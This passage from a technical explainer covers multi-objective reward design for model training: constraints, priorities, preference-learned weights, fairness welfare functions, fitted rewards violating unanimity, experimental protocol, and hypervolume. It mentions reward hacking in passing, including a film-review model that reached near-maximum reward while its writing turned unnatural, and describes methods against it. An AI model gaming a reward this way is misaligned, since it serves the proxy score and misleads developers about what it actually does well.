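A designer can also avoid choosing weights by maximising one component subject to a minimum on another. If some policy meets the minimum, the result is weakly Pareto-optimal, because any policy better on both components would also meet the minimum. Breaking ties in favour of the constrained component makes the result fully Pareto-optimal.

In the four-action example, suppose the designer maximises correctness subject to an average brevity of at least 0.25. The best randomised policy mixes a1 and a2 equally, with a correctness of 0.75. If the policy must choose a single action, the best choice is a4, which no weighted sum selects.

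To set a constraint, the designer has to know an acceptable level rather than an exchange rate. This can be easier, such as when a product has a fixed limit on response time. But the designer also needs to know that the level is achievable, and a badly chosen level still implies an exchange rate. At the randomised optimum above, raising the minimum brevity by 0.01 reduces correctness by 0.01. A designer who finds that loss too large should lower the minimum.

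A minimum on an average also allows some very bad episodes. If harmlessness runs from 0 to 1, a policy can average 0.95 while 5% of its answers are as harmful as possible. A designer who wants to exclude such answers has to constrain each answer or the probability of a bad one.

Strict priority means maximising the most important component and using the next one only to break ties. The result is always Pareto-optimal. To justify it, the designer must believe that no gain on the lower component could make up for even the smallest loss on the higher one. Suppose two policies score (0.999, 0.1) and (0.998, 0.9) on safety and helpfulness. Strict priority for safety selects the first, which is barely helpful, because of a 0.001 difference that may be smaller than the error in the safety score. Trust-Anchored Gating is less strict, because a short correct answer can earn twice as much as a long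 correct one.

### Where can the weights come from?

Regret is small when the weights are nearly right, so any good evidence about the weights is useful, including people's comparisons. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), an expert compares two episodes and judges that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better on some objective.

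In the model, a clear preference becomes more likely as the sum of the utility differences across objectives grows. Incomparability becomes more likely as the differences vary more from one objective to another. Suppose there are two objectives and the model's settings for indifference, incomparability and sensitivity to conflict are 0.5, 0 and 1. If an episode is better by 2 on both objectives, the expert prefers it with probability 0.73. If it is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, the expert calls the pair incomparable with probability 0.82.

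Sufficiently varied comparisons determine the sum of the utilities, so a developer can recover a composite that reflects the expert's own priorities. They don't fully determine the separate objectives. If the developer has learned the distribution of the expert's answers exactly, the guarantees are as follows:

- *Equal weights.* A policy that maximises the equally weighted sum of the learned rewards is Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, however many there are.
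- *Two objectives.* The same holds for any positive weights on the learned rewards.
- *Three objectives.* It holds for weights close enough to equal. Other weights guarantee only approximate Pareto-optimality, meaning that no policy is better on every objective by more than a certain margin.

Drago and colleagues prove a theorem under which weights close to equal give Pareto-optimal policies even with more than three objectives, although they describe the guarantees as vacuous in that case. The range of such weights shrinks as objectives are added.

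Even with two objectives, a developer may not know which trade-off the learned rewards represent. In the model, large utility differences have the same effect on incomparability as high sensitivity to conflict, so comparisons can't distinguish the two. If the developer overestimates the sensitivity by a factor of two, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the learned rewards are equivalent to 0.7 and 0.3 on the true ones. The developer also can't tell from the data which objective is which. These results assume that the expert follows the model, that utilities are linear in known features, and that the developer knows the number of objectives.

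*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) estimates weights from how often people report each objective when they compare answers. This is simple, but frequency may not reflect importance. If nearly all the answers are safe, people will rarely mention safety, even if they care about it most.

Another approach is to match demonstrations. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for scoring close to a human-written answer to the same prompt. If the model's answer $y$ scores $r(y)$ and the demonstration $y_d$ scores $r(y_d)$, the new reward is

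$$-\bigl(r(y) - r(y_d)\bigr)^2.$$

For summaries scored on quality and brevity, one method measures the gap between the model's score and the human demonstration's score on each, standardises the gaps and adds them. The demonstrations then set the balance between quality and brevity, so the developer doesn't have to tune a weight on length. This also removes the incentive to push a score far beyond the range seen in human writing. A model trained to write positive film reviews without this restraint earned nearly the highest possible reward, but its writing became unnatural.

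The quality of the demonstrations limits how well the method can work. A summary that is better and shorter than the demonstration gets a lower reward than one that exactly matches it. Rita and colleagues describe the demonstrations as a target on the Pareto front, but the target is dominated if people could have written better summaries at the same length.

If the components are the utilities of different people, designers can choose a welfare function, which combines them according to a view of fairness. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalised Gini function. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Xiong and Singh use the weighted power mean

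$$\Bigl(\sum_i w_i r_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

which is an ordinary weighted average when $p = 1$ and approaches the lowest reward as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The table compares two possible outcomes for two people.

| Welfare function | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average ($p = 1$) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Power mean, equal weights, $p = -1$ | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
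| Lowest utility | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With positive weights, all of these functions except the lowest utility guarantee Pareto-optimality, so this guarantee gives no reason to choose one of them over another. Siddique and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the Gini function also maximises some weighted sum. This result requires the set of returns to be convex, because otherwise the Gini function can select an unsupported policy.

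The Gini function is also symmetric, so swapping two people's utilities leaves its value unchanged. Symmetry is reasonable for people with equal claims but a poor assumption for correctness and brevity, because the analysis of multi-reward hacking showed that a symmetric rule can favour the easier reward.

### When a fitted reward overrules everyone

A reward learned from several people's comparisons can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for rewards that are linear functions of an answer's features and are fitted with a broad class of convex loss functions. The class includes the loss for the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is an S-shaped function of the difference in reward.

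Here is a numerical version of their counterexample. Suppose each answer has two features, and three answers have the values $a = (2, 1)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $c = (0, 0)$. Three quarters of the people prefer answers with a higher sum of the features, and the rest prefer answers with a lower first feature. Each answer has a near-copy, and the copy of $c$ is at $(-0.001, 0.002)$. Everyone prefers this copy to $c$, because its sum is higher and its first feature is lower.

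The two groups disagree about every comparison among $a$, $b$ and $c$. These comparisons involve large differences, so they almost entirely determine the fit, which is approximately 0.76 times the first feature and 0 times the second. The fitted reward is therefore higher for $c$ than for its copy. Getting the unanimous comparison wrong hardly affects the loss, because the difference involved is so small.

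In terms of Harsanyi's theorem, the fitted reward is a weighted sum of the two groups' utilities, but with the wrong weights, about 0 for the majority and about −0.76 for the minority. A composite with positive weights on both utilities would always rank one option above another when both groups prefer it, but the fitting procedure does not require positive weights.

Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule instead. It allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences, then favours answers that win the most majority comparisons. They stress that their results are theoretical and don't show that the rule performs better in practice.

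In a later reply, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each voter as a principle, such as helpfulness or low toxicity. The problem then applies directly to composite rewards, since a fitted reward can favour an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. They prove that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent this, since violations remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks.

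Changing the data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. The fitted reward respects every unanimous preference if at least two principles point in different directions and the compared answers differ equally often in every direction of the feature space, always by the same distance. Covering all directions equally is not enough if the distances vary. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but they may need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover all directions equally. How often real reward models violate unanimity remains an empirical question.

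### An experimental test

For most composites, no theorem connects the optimum to the true reward, so the evidence for effectiveness has to be experimental. A good test would include the following steps:

1. Train on each component alone, with the same model, prompts and amount of computation. If correctness alone gives a better result by the true measure, the added components have done harm.
2. Train with a range of weights, including very unequal ones. A comparison with only equal weights may show that equal weights are bad, not that a new method is good.
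3. Plot the average returns of all the trained policies and mark those that another policy dominates.
4. Report every component separately, along with a measure of the true aim that played no part in training or in choosing the weights. For a writing assistant, this might be ratings by people who don't know which model wrote each answer.
5. Repeat every setting with several random seeds, since the same training procedure can give quite different results.

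*Beyond Binary Rewards* follows part of this plan. It compares the composite reward with a correctness reward alone, and it reports accuracy and calibration separately, both on the training task and on other datasets. Reporting only the composite would have hidden the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar questions after mathematics training.

The number of seeds matters when the differences are small. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five seeds per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a one-point improvement could easily be chance. About 18 seeds per method would reduce the standard error to 0.5.

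Choosing the best of many weightings also biases the result upward. If ten weightings are equally good and each has one run with the same variation, the best result will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Developers should therefore choose the weights using one set of results, then report the performance of new runs on fresh test questions.

### Hypervolume

Researchers who compare sets of policies often summarise each set by its hypervolume, as Van Moffaert and colleagues did for Deep Sea Treasure. With two reward components, the hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles between each policy's returns and a reference point that is worse than every policy on both components, counting any overlap once.

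Suppose method A produces two policies, with returns of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8), and the reference point is (0, 0). The policies cover rectangles with areas of 0.27 and 0.40, and the rectangles overlap by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Method A's hypervolume is therefore 0.27 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.52. If method B produces a single policy with returns of (0.7, 0.7), its hypervolume is 0.49.

A user who weights both components equally should still prefer method B, because its policy is worth 0.7 and the better of A's two policies is worth 0.65. The same is true for any weight on the first component between 1/3 and 2/3. Method A has the larger hypervolume because its policies cover a wider range of trade-offs, but a user who needs only one policy may have no use for that range.

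If every policy in one set is dominated by some policy in a second set, the second set has the larger hypervolume. Otherwise, which set has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.2) reduces A's hypervolume to 0.10 and B's to 0.15, so B's is now larger even though no policy has changed.
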